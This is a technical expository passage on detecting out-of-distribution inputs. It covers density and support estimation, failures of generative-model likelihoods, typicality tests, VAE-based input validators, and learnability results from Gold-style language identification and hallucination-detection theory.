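| 784 | $10^{784}$ | 0.99 |

In two dimensions, halving the error takes a little over four times as many examples. In 784 dimensions, it takes more than $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) times as many.

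Changing pixels independently almost never turns one digit into another. Most of the variation among digits comes from a few things, such as position, size, slant and stroke thickness. The number of independent ways valid inputs can vary is their *intrinsic dimension*. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many dimensions surround it, so covering a curve of length 10 takes about a hundred pieces of length 0.1. At ten cells per dimension, covering the whole 784-dimensional cube would take $10^{784}$ cells, far too many for any training set. If the images of a single digit varied in only five ways, we would need something like $10^5$ cells, which a large training set could cover.

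This also helps with estimating densities. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) derives a rate of convergence that adapts to a version of the intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension does not have to be known in advance because it can be estimated from the examples. If the examples lie along a curve, doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of examples within that radius. On a surface the number roughly quadruples, and in $k$ dimensions it grows by a factor of about $2^k$. *On consistent estimation of dimension values* (2024) proves that an estimator based on this idea converges to the correct value as the sample grows.

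A low intrinsic dimension makes the problem much easier, but the balls still extend in all 784 directions, so unless their radius is very small, they also include inputs just off the surface where valid digits lie. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what an image shows. If a thin 1 moves sideways by more than its own width, it no longer overlaps the original, and the two images are as far apart as two unrelated, non-overlapping drawings with the same amount of ink. The model therefore needs an example for each position.

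Rare valid inputs are another problem. *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023) explains that the known convergence rates for the union of balls rely on a condition called *standardness*, which roughly requires every small ball centred on a valid input to hold a fair amount of probability for its size. An unusual but legitimate way of writing a 7 may violate this condition in practice, and the model will wrongly refuse it until the training data includes an example.

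### Why not use the convex hull?

Another way to fill the gaps between examples is to accept every weighted average of them. These averages form the *convex hull*, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal density support* (Brunel, 2013) describes the hull as a natural estimate when the support is known to be convex. If the support is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces, Brunel constructs an estimator whose rate of convergence does not depend on the dimension. A strong enough assumption about shape can therefore remove much of the difficulty of estimating the support in high dimensions.

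However, the assumption is false for digits. The convex hull contains the average of a 0 and a 1, which shows both digits overlaid, each at half brightness, and is neither a 0 nor a 1.

In high dimensions the hull can also leave out nearly all new valid inputs. Suppose valid inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, so each coordinate independently has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 784 terms that average 1, so a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the origin. A new sample therefore extends about 28 in its own direction. If we measure how far 60,000 training samples extend in that same direction, the largest value is usually a little over 4, because the training samples are independent of the direction and their extents follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution. A weighted average cannot extend further than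 the furthest of the points it averages, so the new sample is far outside the hull. We would need more than $10^{170}$ training samples to expect one to extend as far as 28.

Real digits vary in far fewer ways than this, so they would lie less far outside the hull. But the hull would still have the wrong shape, because it would include images of two digits superimposed, no matter how many digits were used to build it.

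### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Neural networks can learn much more complicated distributions than kernels, which suggests using them to model the density directly. A *generative model* learns an approximation $p(x)$ to the distribution of its training inputs. In 1994 Bishop proposed refusing inputs to which such a model gives a low density, because a classifier was probably trained on too few examples near them to be reliable.

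Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this proposal on images. Their main model, Glow, is a *normalising flow*. It transforms an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ of the same length, in a way that can be reversed, and it assumes that $z$ follows a simple distribution such as a standard normal. The density of the image is then

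$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|,$$

where the second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The table gives the result in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher density.

| Training set | Valid test pictures | Foreign pictures |
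|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Both models gave higher densities to pictures unlike those they were trained on than to pictures of the kind they were trained on. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. This makes the density of an average house-number picture about $10^{990}$ times that of an average CIFAR-10 picture. A rule that rejects low-density inputs would therefore reject CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

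Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than images like those they were trained on. Averaging five separately trained models or stopping training earlier made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density than house numbers.

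To explain this, they approximated the log density near the average image $x_0$ by a quadratic function. Suppose the valid and foreign pictures have the same average, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Then the foreign pictures' advantage in average log density is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{ \nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_{\text{foreign}} - \Sigma_{\text{valid}}\big) \right\},$$

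where each $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. If the log density curves downwards from a peak, $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative, so the foreign pictures have an advantage whenever they vary less. The house numbers do vary less. On one measure, their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image, the formula predicts the wrong ranking whatever values the model's weights take.

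Nalisnick and colleagues admit that the approximation is crude, but they could test it. Making a picture greyer reduces its variance, which according to the approximation should raise its density, and it did. Images of a single flat colour had even higher density, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. The density seemed to depend much more on smoothness and contrast than on what the picture showed.

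### The densest image is not a typical one

It seems paradoxical that a model can give house numbers such high densities and yet, when asked to generate pictures, never produce one. The 784-dimensional normal distribution has the same property. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

so the densest point is the origin. The density there is $e^{784/2}$, or about $10^{170}$, times the density at a typical sample. But samples are almost never near the origin. Their distance from it averages about 28 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and the probability of a sample within 14 of the origin is less than $10^{-108}$. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is so little volume near the origin that even an enormous density there adds up to almost no probability.

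If the origin represents a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, even though the distribution would never produce it. A rule that refuses low-density inputs would accept it with the highest possible score.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose refusing inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. They take a batch of $M$ inputs and compare its average negative log density with the average over the training set, $\hat H$:

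$$\left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H \right| \le \epsilon$$

To choose $\epsilon$, they draw many random batches of held-out valid pictures and find a threshold that almost all the batches satisfy. The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test rejected. In these settings, the test wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid batches.

| Model and training set | Foreign pictures | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
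|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, clothing | MNIST digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test succeeds in several cases where a simple density threshold fails, but usually only with batches. Averaging over 25 pictures makes a small shift in density detectable. A single photograph provides much less evidence, and a result for a batch does not show which of its pictures are foreign. The test also did badly when the foreign pictures were similar to the valid ones. With CIFAR-10 as the valid set, it rejected only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, even with 150 pictures per batch.

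PixelCNN's failure on printed letters is harder to fix. The letters' densities had almost exactly the same distribution as the clothing's, so no test based only on density could separate the two, however large the batch. The same thing happened when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. They conclude that this limitation may be worse than the one they first reported, because there is no unusual density to detect.

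### Typical in which respect?

A test for typicality also requires choosing which property should be typical. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the normal distribution. The origin is extremely unusual when judged by distance from the origin, but looks ordinary when judged by the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for almost every sample.

An input can also have a typical distance from the origin but an unusual average coordinate. In 784 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are all 1 is 28 from the origin, which is a typical distance. But the averages of real samples have a standard deviation of 1/28, so this point's average of 1 is 28 standard deviations from 0. Checking both properties therefore detects inputs that checking either one alone would miss.

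Nalisnick and colleagues compared their density test with one that transforms each image with Glow and checks whether the result lies at the right distance from the origin. For the model trained on clothing, the distance test rejected 96% of pairs of printed letters, compared with 8% for the density test. But the distance test rejected none of the batches of MNIST digits, even with 25 digits in each, while the density test rejected all batches of 10 or more.

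Density also depends on how one writes the data down, which is arbitrary. Suppose an image has one pixel, whose brightness $b$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the file stores $b$, all such images have the same density. If it stores $b^2$ instead, the density of the stored value is $1/(2b)$, which is 5 for a dark pixel with $b = 0.1$ and 0.5 for a white one. The images and their probabilities are the same, but the dark image is now ten times as dense as the white one. The typicality test and minimum-volume sets have the same weakness, because the test uses the density and a change of coordinates also changes volumes.

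### Comparing two densities

A ratio of two densities avoids this problem. If we have one density for valid inputs and another for foreign inputs, a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, and the factor cancels. Li and colleagues argue that a ratio is also what the task calls for. We want to know how probable it is that $x$ is foreign, which depends on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x \mid \text{valid})},$$

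and a generative model of valid inputs supplies only the denominator.

They give a one-dimensional example. Valid inputs come from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs come from $N(2,1)$. A model that uses $N(\mu, 1)$ as its density ranks inputs by how close they are to $\mu$. The most accurate model of the valid inputs has $\mu = 0$, and its AUROC is 0.86. Moving $\mu$ to −2 describes the valid inputs much less accurately but raises the AUROC to 0.92. This is because the model with $\mu = 0$ ranks inputs of −2 and 2 equally, even though the foreign inputs are centred to the right of the valid ones. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model ranks smaller inputs as more likely to be valid, which is the best possible ranking for these two distributions.

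The example proves that a better density model can be a worse detector, but it is not a reason to prefer inaccurate models. Choosing the inaccurate model here requires knowing that the foreign inputs will come from the right. If they come from $N(-2,1)$ instead, the detector that accepts the smallest inputs has an AUROC of 0.08, while the accurate model has 0.86. The accurate model is a sensible compromise when the foreign inputs could come from either side.

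The ratio can also incorporate an assumption about the foreign inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues describe such a method by Ren and colleagues, who trained a second PixelCNN on perturbed versions of the valid data as a model of the "background". As an invented example, suppose a model of clothing gives a shirt a log density of −2,000 and a digit −1,300, so the digit scores higher. If the background model gives the shirt −2,300 and the digit −1,350, subtracting these values leaves 300 for the shirt and 50 for the digit, so the shirt now scores higher. The subtraction removes the effect of features that raise an image's density under both models, such as a large black area.

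Choosing a background model amounts to choosing a set of outliers. With unlimited data, a classifier that learned an extra "none of these" class from the same perturbed pictures would estimate the same ratio, so both methods have the same weakness on inputs that resemble neither training set.

### Better models are not always better detectors

Li and colleagues looked for the same conflict in realistic models. They modeled the features of a ResNet-50 with a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of normal distributions with one for each ImageNet class. The Mahalanobis score is based on this mixture. They then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally variable. The mixture described valid pictures less and less accurately, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

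The second test used normalising flows of several sizes, trained on photographs of faces, to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The flows that modelled faces worst were poor detectors. Detection improved at first as the flows modelled faces better, but then got worse.

The third test used the Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator trained on ImageNet. Its error in removing noise from a picture gives an approximate bound on the picture's likelihood. The error identified iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, though it had never trained on the texture collection. It had apparently learned to restore pictures in general, which improves it as an image model but makes its error less reliable for detecting pictures unlike its training data.

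Li and colleagues suggest that a density model should ignore differences that do not affect validity. In their example, a training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a given breed of cat appears 100 times as often as a given breed of dog. An accurate model of breeds will then assign every dog a much lower probability than any cat, which does not help detect foreign inputs such as cars. A model that only distinguishes "dog" from "cat" would assign them equal probability. But the right level of detail depends on what the user counts as foreign.

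### Generative models as input validators

Software engineers can use a validity check when they test classifiers. Test generators alter images to find ones that a classifier gets wrong, but an error means little if the altered image no longer shows anything the classifier should recognise. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE to filter out such images. Their validator measures how probable an image is given the VAE's reconstruction of it, and rejects images that score below a threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated valid images from a foreign set, so the method needs some foreign examples.

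The validators worked well on the foreign sets used to choose the threshold. The MNIST validator rejected 0.3% of digits and accepted 1.4% of clothing. The house-number validator rejected 2.4% of valid pictures and accepted 6.2% of CIFAR-10. Dola and colleagues picked these two valid sets because generative models trained on them do not assign higher likelihood to foreign pictures. Models trained on sets such as CIFAR-10 do, so the results are little evidence of how well validation would work for those sets.

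They then applied the validators to images from three test generators and found that 42% were invalid on average. Adding the VAE's score to one generator's objective produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST classifiers and 1.6 times as many for house-number classifiers. They also sketch a "defensive" network that runs the validator first and returns an error if the input fails, as a program might check for zero before dividing.

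However, the validators did not always agree about which images were invalid. A generator called DLFuzz made images from MNIST digits to test four classifiers. The VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of the images for three of the classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth, while a validator based on a version of PixelCNN rejected all of them. Both validators had separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, so that test had not shown how differently they would treat altered digits.

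Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, recruited 220 people to judge whether images from five generators were valid. The study defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list. (This excludes the scrawl between a 4 and a 9, which has a correct label that nobody may be able to give confidently.) Two people judged each image, and the study kept only the images on which both agreed about validity. Riccio and Tonella compared these judgements with those of two validators, the one by Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but sets its threshold from valid images alone.

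Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which they consider a good match. Adding up their published counts gives a less favourable picture:

| Task | Images people found valid | Wrongly rejected: Dola / SelfOracle | Images people found invalid | Correctly rejected: Dola / SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 459 | 138 / 60 | 19 | 0 / 0 |
| House numbers | 296 | 78 / 47 | 70 | 40 / 29 |
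| ImageNet | 64 | 0 / 0 | 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 819 | 216 / 107 | 95 | 40 / 29 |

People judged 819 of the 914 images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have matched their judgments 90% of the time. The validator by Dola and colleagues matched them 70% of the time, and SelfOracle 81%. Neither rejected more than half of the invalid images. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, so their match rates were high only because few of the images were invalid.

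The mistakes follow from what a VAE learns. The generator DeepXplore often changed the black background of MNIST digits to grey. People could still read most of these digits, but the VAEs were trained only on black backgrounds and reconstructed the images badly. The validator by Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 images that people found valid, and accepted all 18 that people found invalid. Another generator turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines. People could read 46 of these 76 images, but the two validators accepted only one between them.

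The ImageNet validators, by contrast, accepted invalid images. ImageNet is so varied that their VAEs had learned edges, colours and textures from which they could reconstruct almost any picture. Both validators accepted one generator's patchworks, which people did not recognise as any real object.

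## What can be learned from valid examples alone

A validator trained only on valid pictures has no examples of the boundary between valid and invalid pictures. A better model of the valid pictures might make up for this. Learning theorists have studied more generally whether any method that learns from valid examples alone can come with a guarantee.

In the usual formal version, valid inputs come from a distribution $D_{\text{in}}$ and foreign inputs from a distribution $D_{\text{out}}$. The learner receives random examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ and none from $D_{\text{out}}$, then outputs a rule that accepts or refuses any input. If a share $\alpha$ of later inputs is foreign, the rule's error rate is

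$$R = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{refuse}) + \alpha\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accept}).$$

Accepting everything gives an error rate of $\alpha$, and refusing everything gives $1-\alpha$.

The learner does not know the two distributions, but it has a list of possible pairs that represents our assumptions and includes the true pair. Everything from $D_{\text{out}}$ counts as foreign, even a 7 written in chalk, so the theorems are about nonsensical inputs only if $D_{\text{out}}$ produces only such inputs.

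### How many examples are enough

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines two standards of success. Detection is *uniformly learnable* if we can say in advance how many examples are enough, whichever pair on the list is true. For example, 10,000 examples might always be enough to bring the error rate within one percentage point of the best possible, with 95% probability. Detection is *non-uniformly learnable* if the learner always stops eventually and its rule then reaches the same accuracy with the same probability, even if no fixed number of examples is enough for every pair.

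*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether non-uniform learnability is a useful notion. One reason for doubt is that the number of examples needed can depend on the unknown answer, so nobody knows when there are enough. This is less of a concern here because Garov and Chaudhuri's definition requires the learner to decide when to stop.

### Why assumptions are necessary

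Fang, Li and colleagues proved several impossibility theorems in a 2022 conference paper, and extended that work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Detection is not learnable if the detector must handle every possible pair of distributions for valid and out-of-distribution inputs, because the two distributions may overlap.

Suppose valid inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2, and foreign inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 3. If 10% of later inputs are foreign, the best rule accepts everything up to 2 and has an error rate of 5%. If 90% are foreign, that rule has an error rate of 45%, and refusing everything above 1 is better. Valid examples contain no information about the share of foreign inputs, so no learner can match the best rule in both cases.

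AUROC does not depend on the share of test inputs that are foreign, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for it. Two foreign distributions can require opposite rankings of the same inputs, as $N(2,1)$ and $N(-2,1)$ did when the valid inputs came from $N(0,1)$.

They then assumed that the supports are disjoint, so that a perfect rule exists. Their theorem for this case uses the *VC dimension* of a family of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "accept everything below $t$" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them accepts the larger of two numbers and refuses the smaller. A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform learnability when the learner has labelled examples of both kinds. Fang and colleagues showed that this guarantee fails with valid examples alone if every input is refused by some rule in the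 family and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that disjoint supports are still not enough when the learner can output any rule and the requirement is only non-uniform learnability. The failure therefore can't be explained by the limits of a family of rules with finite VC dimension, which may not contain a good rule for every pair.

To see why, suppose valid inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 1,000 examples, the learner stops and outputs a rule that accepts at least 99% of that range. Now suppose instead that valid inputs never fall in a gap one billionth wide around some number $x$, and that every foreign input is exactly $x$. The chance that any of the original 1,000 examples was in that gap is about one in a million, so the learner almost certainly stops at the same point with a similar rule. That rule accepts $x$ for about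 99% of the possible values of $x$. More examples do not help, because the gap could be narrower still.

An invalid date such as 31 April is like $x$ because it falls between two valid dates. A learner that treats everything between its examples as valid will accept 31 April, but one that doesn't will also refuse valid dates it has not seen.

Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the family always contained a perfect rule. The example also disproves this, because the rules "accept every number from 0 to 1 except $x$" have a VC dimension of 1 and one of them is always perfect, but Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair with disjoint supports. If half of later inputs are foreign, this bound is 25%.

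Fang and colleagues also have positive results. For rules computed by fully connected networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. In the finite case, a learner can memorise its examples and refuse everything else. With $N$ possible inputs, the expected share of valid inputs it has not seen after $n$ examples is at most $N/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Bringing this bound down to 5% takes about $7N$ examples. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about $10^{2466}$ grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee is useless for them.

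### Accepting only what must be valid

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general procedure for using whatever assumptions we have. Given the examples $S$, find every pair on the list that could have produced them, and accept an input only if none of those pairs would make it foreign:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \text{ consistent with } S} \{x : x \notin \text{support of } D_{\text{out}}\}$$

The true pair is always among the consistent ones, so the procedure never accepts a foreign input and can err only by refusing valid ones. If we assume only that the supports are disjoint, every unseen input is foreign under some consistent pair, so the procedure accepts only the training examples.

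Learning from valid examples alone becomes useful when we know that every foreign input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every valid one. Any input within $\tau$ of an example is then safe to accept. With $\tau = 0.1$ and examples at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6, the learner accepts everything from 0.1 to 0.35 and from 0.5 to 0.7. The accepted region is again a union of balls, but the gap now fixes their radius, so it does not have to shrink as examples accumulate.

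If we also know how large the region of valid inputs can be, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Suppose the valid inputs lie within an interval of length 10, which we cut into 100 pieces of length 0.1. The learner can refuse a valid input only if no example has landed in its piece. By the same bound as for memorising, the expected share of valid inputs refused after $n$ examples is at most $100/(en)$, so with 736 examples it is at most 5%.

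Without a limit on size, no fixed number of examples is enough. For any $N$, we can place $3N$ inputs more than $\tau$ apart and choose $2N$ of them at random to be valid and equally likely, leaving the other $N$ foreign. $N$ examples reveal at most half of the valid inputs, and nothing distinguishes the remaining valid inputs from the foreign ones. Accepting all the unseen inputs gives an error rate of $\alpha$, and refusing them all gives at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error below the smaller of these two numbers.

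A non-uniform learner can still succeed by testing its region on new valid examples and learning until it refuses few of them. Testing on held-out digits cannot normally show whether a region is too loose, but here the known gap ensures that it isn't.

The learner must know the width of the gap. The example with $x$ also had a gap, but the learner could not determine how narrow it was. Valid examples cannot be used to confirm an assumed gap either, because they contain no information about where foreign inputs lie.

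A useful gap is hard to specify for images because pixel distance poorly reflects what they show. Adding a short tail to a 0 makes it a Q but changes few pixels, so balls small enough to exclude the Q would miss many new digits. Even when the gap is known, the number of examples needed still grows with dimension, because the learner needs one near every part of the valid region.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap between valid and invalid inputs is more plausible in the features of a suitably trained network, and distance-based detector scores rely on such a gap. But when Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped with its features for cats. Nobody could have discovered this from cat pictures alone, however many they had.

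### Smooth densities and convex supports

A smooth density can take the place of a known gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use *Hölder continuity*, which limits how fast a density $f$ can change:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

Suppose the density of valid inputs differs between any two inputs by at most the distance between them (Hölder continuity with $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$), and is 0.5 at some input. No input is both valid and foreign, so the density is zero at every foreign input, and the nearest one must be at least 0.5 away. The learner can therefore estimate the density and accept inputs where it is high enough, rejecting only those valid inputs that are rare. If instead the foreign density is smooth, it must be close to zero near every valid input, so the learner can accept inputs within a small distance of the examples and let in few foreign ones.

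The theorem relies on an estimate that converges to the true density, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which Glow gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs never produces house numbers, Glow's estimate was badly wrong for those images.

The table summarises Garov and Chaudhuri's results.

| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
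|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Known gap between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the valid support also has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports; valid or foreign density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the valid support also has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports; convex valid support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports; convex valid support; valid inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

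If the support is convex, the procedure accepts the convex hull of the examples. This fails if nearly all the valid inputs lie exactly on a circle and the rest lie inside it. The hull of any finite set of examples is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the procedure rejects nearly all new valid inputs. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out this case, because a circle has no area and would have zero probability. But a distribution concentrated in a very thin ring is almost as bad, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every such ring.

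### Assumptions about the rule

We can restrict the rule that determines which inputs are valid instead of restricting the distributions. Suppose a sensor reading is valid if it lies between two unknown limits. The learner can accept everything from its smallest example to its largest. After $n$ examples, the expected share of valid readings it refuses is at most $2/(n+1)$, or 2% for 99 examples. This holds for any distribution of readings and doesn't require a gap between valid and invalid ones.

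*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result, from the 1980s. A family of possible rules is uniformly learnable from valid examples alone exactly when it still has a finite VC dimension after every intersection of finitely many of its rules is added. The learner accepts the *closure* of its examples, which is the set of inputs accepted by every rule consistent with those examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure also accepts the closure if any input that the true rule rejects might be foreign.

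Intervals pass this test because the intersection of two overlapping intervals is another interval. Rules of the form "everything except $x$" fail because intersecting them can exclude any finite set of inputs. Half-planes, which accept everything on one side of a line, also fail because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. The new theorems by Ben-David and colleagues concern learners that must output a rule from the original family, which is even harder.

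Some of these families become learnable if the learner can ask whether inputs it chooses are valid. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on learning theory allowed such questions, and Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, studied which families they make learnable. The learner also receives random valid examples and must never accept an invalid input.

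Half-planes and their higher-dimensional versions are learnable in this model. On a line between a valid input and an invalid one, asking whether the midpoint is valid halves the segment that could contain the boundary, so 20 questions narrow it to about a millionth of its length. But if at most one of infinitely many inputs is invalid, and it could be any of them, the family remains unlearnable because each question checks one input and leaves infinitely many unchecked.

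### Identifying a set from its members

For text, we can drop the distributions and treat the valid inputs as a set of strings. In 1967 Mark Gold studied how to learn such a set, which he called a language, from its members. The learner has a list of possible sets. An adversary picks one and presents its members one at a time, in any order, so that each member eventually appears. After each example the learner guesses a set. It *identifies* the set *in the limit* if, after some point, all its guesses are correct. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses and does not have to detect when it has succeeded.

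Suppose the possible sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the examples begin 12, 18, 30, 4, its guesses are the multiples of 12, 6, 6 and 2. If the true set is the even numbers, 2 must appear eventually, and from then on the guess will always be right. But the learner can never be certain that an odd number will not appear later.

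In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every set $L$ on the list has a *tell-tale*, a finite subset $T$ of $L$ such that no set on the list contains $T$ and is a proper subset of $L$. Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can guess $L$ without the risk that the true set is a proper subset of $L$. For the multiples of $i$, the single number $i$ is a tell-tale, because any set of multiples that contains $i$ also contains every multiple of $i$.

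*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a simple list of sets for which identification fails. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer $i$, the set of all integers except $i$. Any finite collection of integers also fits a set that leaves out some other integer, so the set of all integers has no tell-tale, and an adversary can exploit this.

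1. Choose a number $n_1$ and present the other integers in a fixed order, such as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2. The learner must eventually guess "everything except $n_1$", or it would fail if that were the true set.
2. As soon as it does, present the earliest integer still missing from the order. Then choose a new number $n_2$ that has not appeared, and continue without it until the learner guesses "everything except $n_2$".
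3. Repeat this forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the true set is all the integers, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

Charikar and colleagues show that the learner can succeed on this list if it can make two guesses at each step and only one has to be right. One guess is always "all integers", and the other leaves out the first integer that has not yet appeared. This would not help a filter, because one guess includes the input in doubt and the other excludes it.

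### Detecting invalid outputs

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's framework to false statements by language models. Let $K$ be the set of all correct statements and $G$ the set of statements a model can produce. A detector sees the members of $K$ one at a time and can check whether any statement is in $G$. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

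A detector provably exists for a list of possible sets exactly when the list is identifiable in the limit. Given an identifier, the detector can check more and more of the model's statements against the identifier's current guess. Once the guess is correct and the checks have reached a false statement, the detector reports it from then on.

Conversely, suppose we have a detector and want to identify $K$. We can run the detector on each set on the list, as if that set were a model's output, and guess the first set that contains all the examples and passes the detector. The examples eventually eliminate any set that lacks some member of $K$, and the detector eliminates any set that contains something outside $K$.

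Detection is impossible for the list made up of "all integers" and, for each $i$, "all integers except $i$". Karbasi and colleagues say the same of the list of multiples of $i$, but this is a mistake, because that list satisfies Angluin's condition.

Labelled negative examples make detection possible for every countable list. Suppose the adversary must present every possible statement, each with a label for whether it is in $K$. The detector reports a problem as soon as a statement labelled false turns out to be in $G$. If $G$ contains a false statement, that statement will eventually appear, and the detector will report it.

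### Why generating is easier

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider a learner that only has to produce new members of the true set. They prove that this is possible for every countable list of infinite sets, including lists for which no learner can identify the true set.

A learner can still succeed at generation on the list that made identification impossible, by always producing an unseen integer larger than any it has produced before. If the true set leaves out $i$, the outputs eventually pass $i$ and are valid from then on. The learner never determines which number is invalid, or whether there is one. A filter cannot avoid the problem this way, because it has to classify whatever input a user sends.

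In the general method, the learner at step $t$ keeps those of the first $t$ sets in the list that contain all the examples so far. A kept set is *critical* if it lies inside every kept set before it. The learner outputs an unseen member of the last critical set. The true set eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical set later in the list lies inside it, so all outputs from then on are valid.

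A generator trained only on valid examples may produce outputs from an increasingly narrow part of the true set. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of candidate sets, a large class of generators, including those that predict one word at a time, cannot both avoid invalid outputs and cover all the valid ones. With negative examples, both are possible for every countable list. A filter faces a similar conflict between accepting nonsense and refusing unusual but valid inputs.

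### From outputs to inputs

Karbasi and colleagues' theorem is about a model's outputs, so applying it to inputs is an inference. Let $K$ be the set of valid inputs and $G$ the set of inputs that a particular filter accepts. Deciding whether the filter ever accepts nonsense is then the same mathematical problem as the one in the theorem. For many lists of candidates for $K$, no procedure given only valid inputs as examples can reliably decide this, even in the limit.

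The theorem does not apply to judging a single input. A filter can refuse each input until it appears among the examples and accept it afterwards. For any fixed input, this is eventually correct, whatever the list and without any negative examples. But at any given time the filter refuses every valid input it has not seen, so it is useless in practice. Eventual correctness is therefore too weak a standard for single inputs. A better standard also requires the filter to accept most new valid inputs after a reasonable number of examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's theorems are closer to this standard.

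The inference also requires infinitely many possible inputs. There are infinitely many strings of text if their length is unlimited, but only finitely many images of a given size. With finitely many inputs, the learner eventually sees every valid one, so identification is always possible, though only after an impractically long time. The theorem also assumes that each input is either valid or not, but whether a question is valid may depend on its context.

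### What the theorems imply in practice

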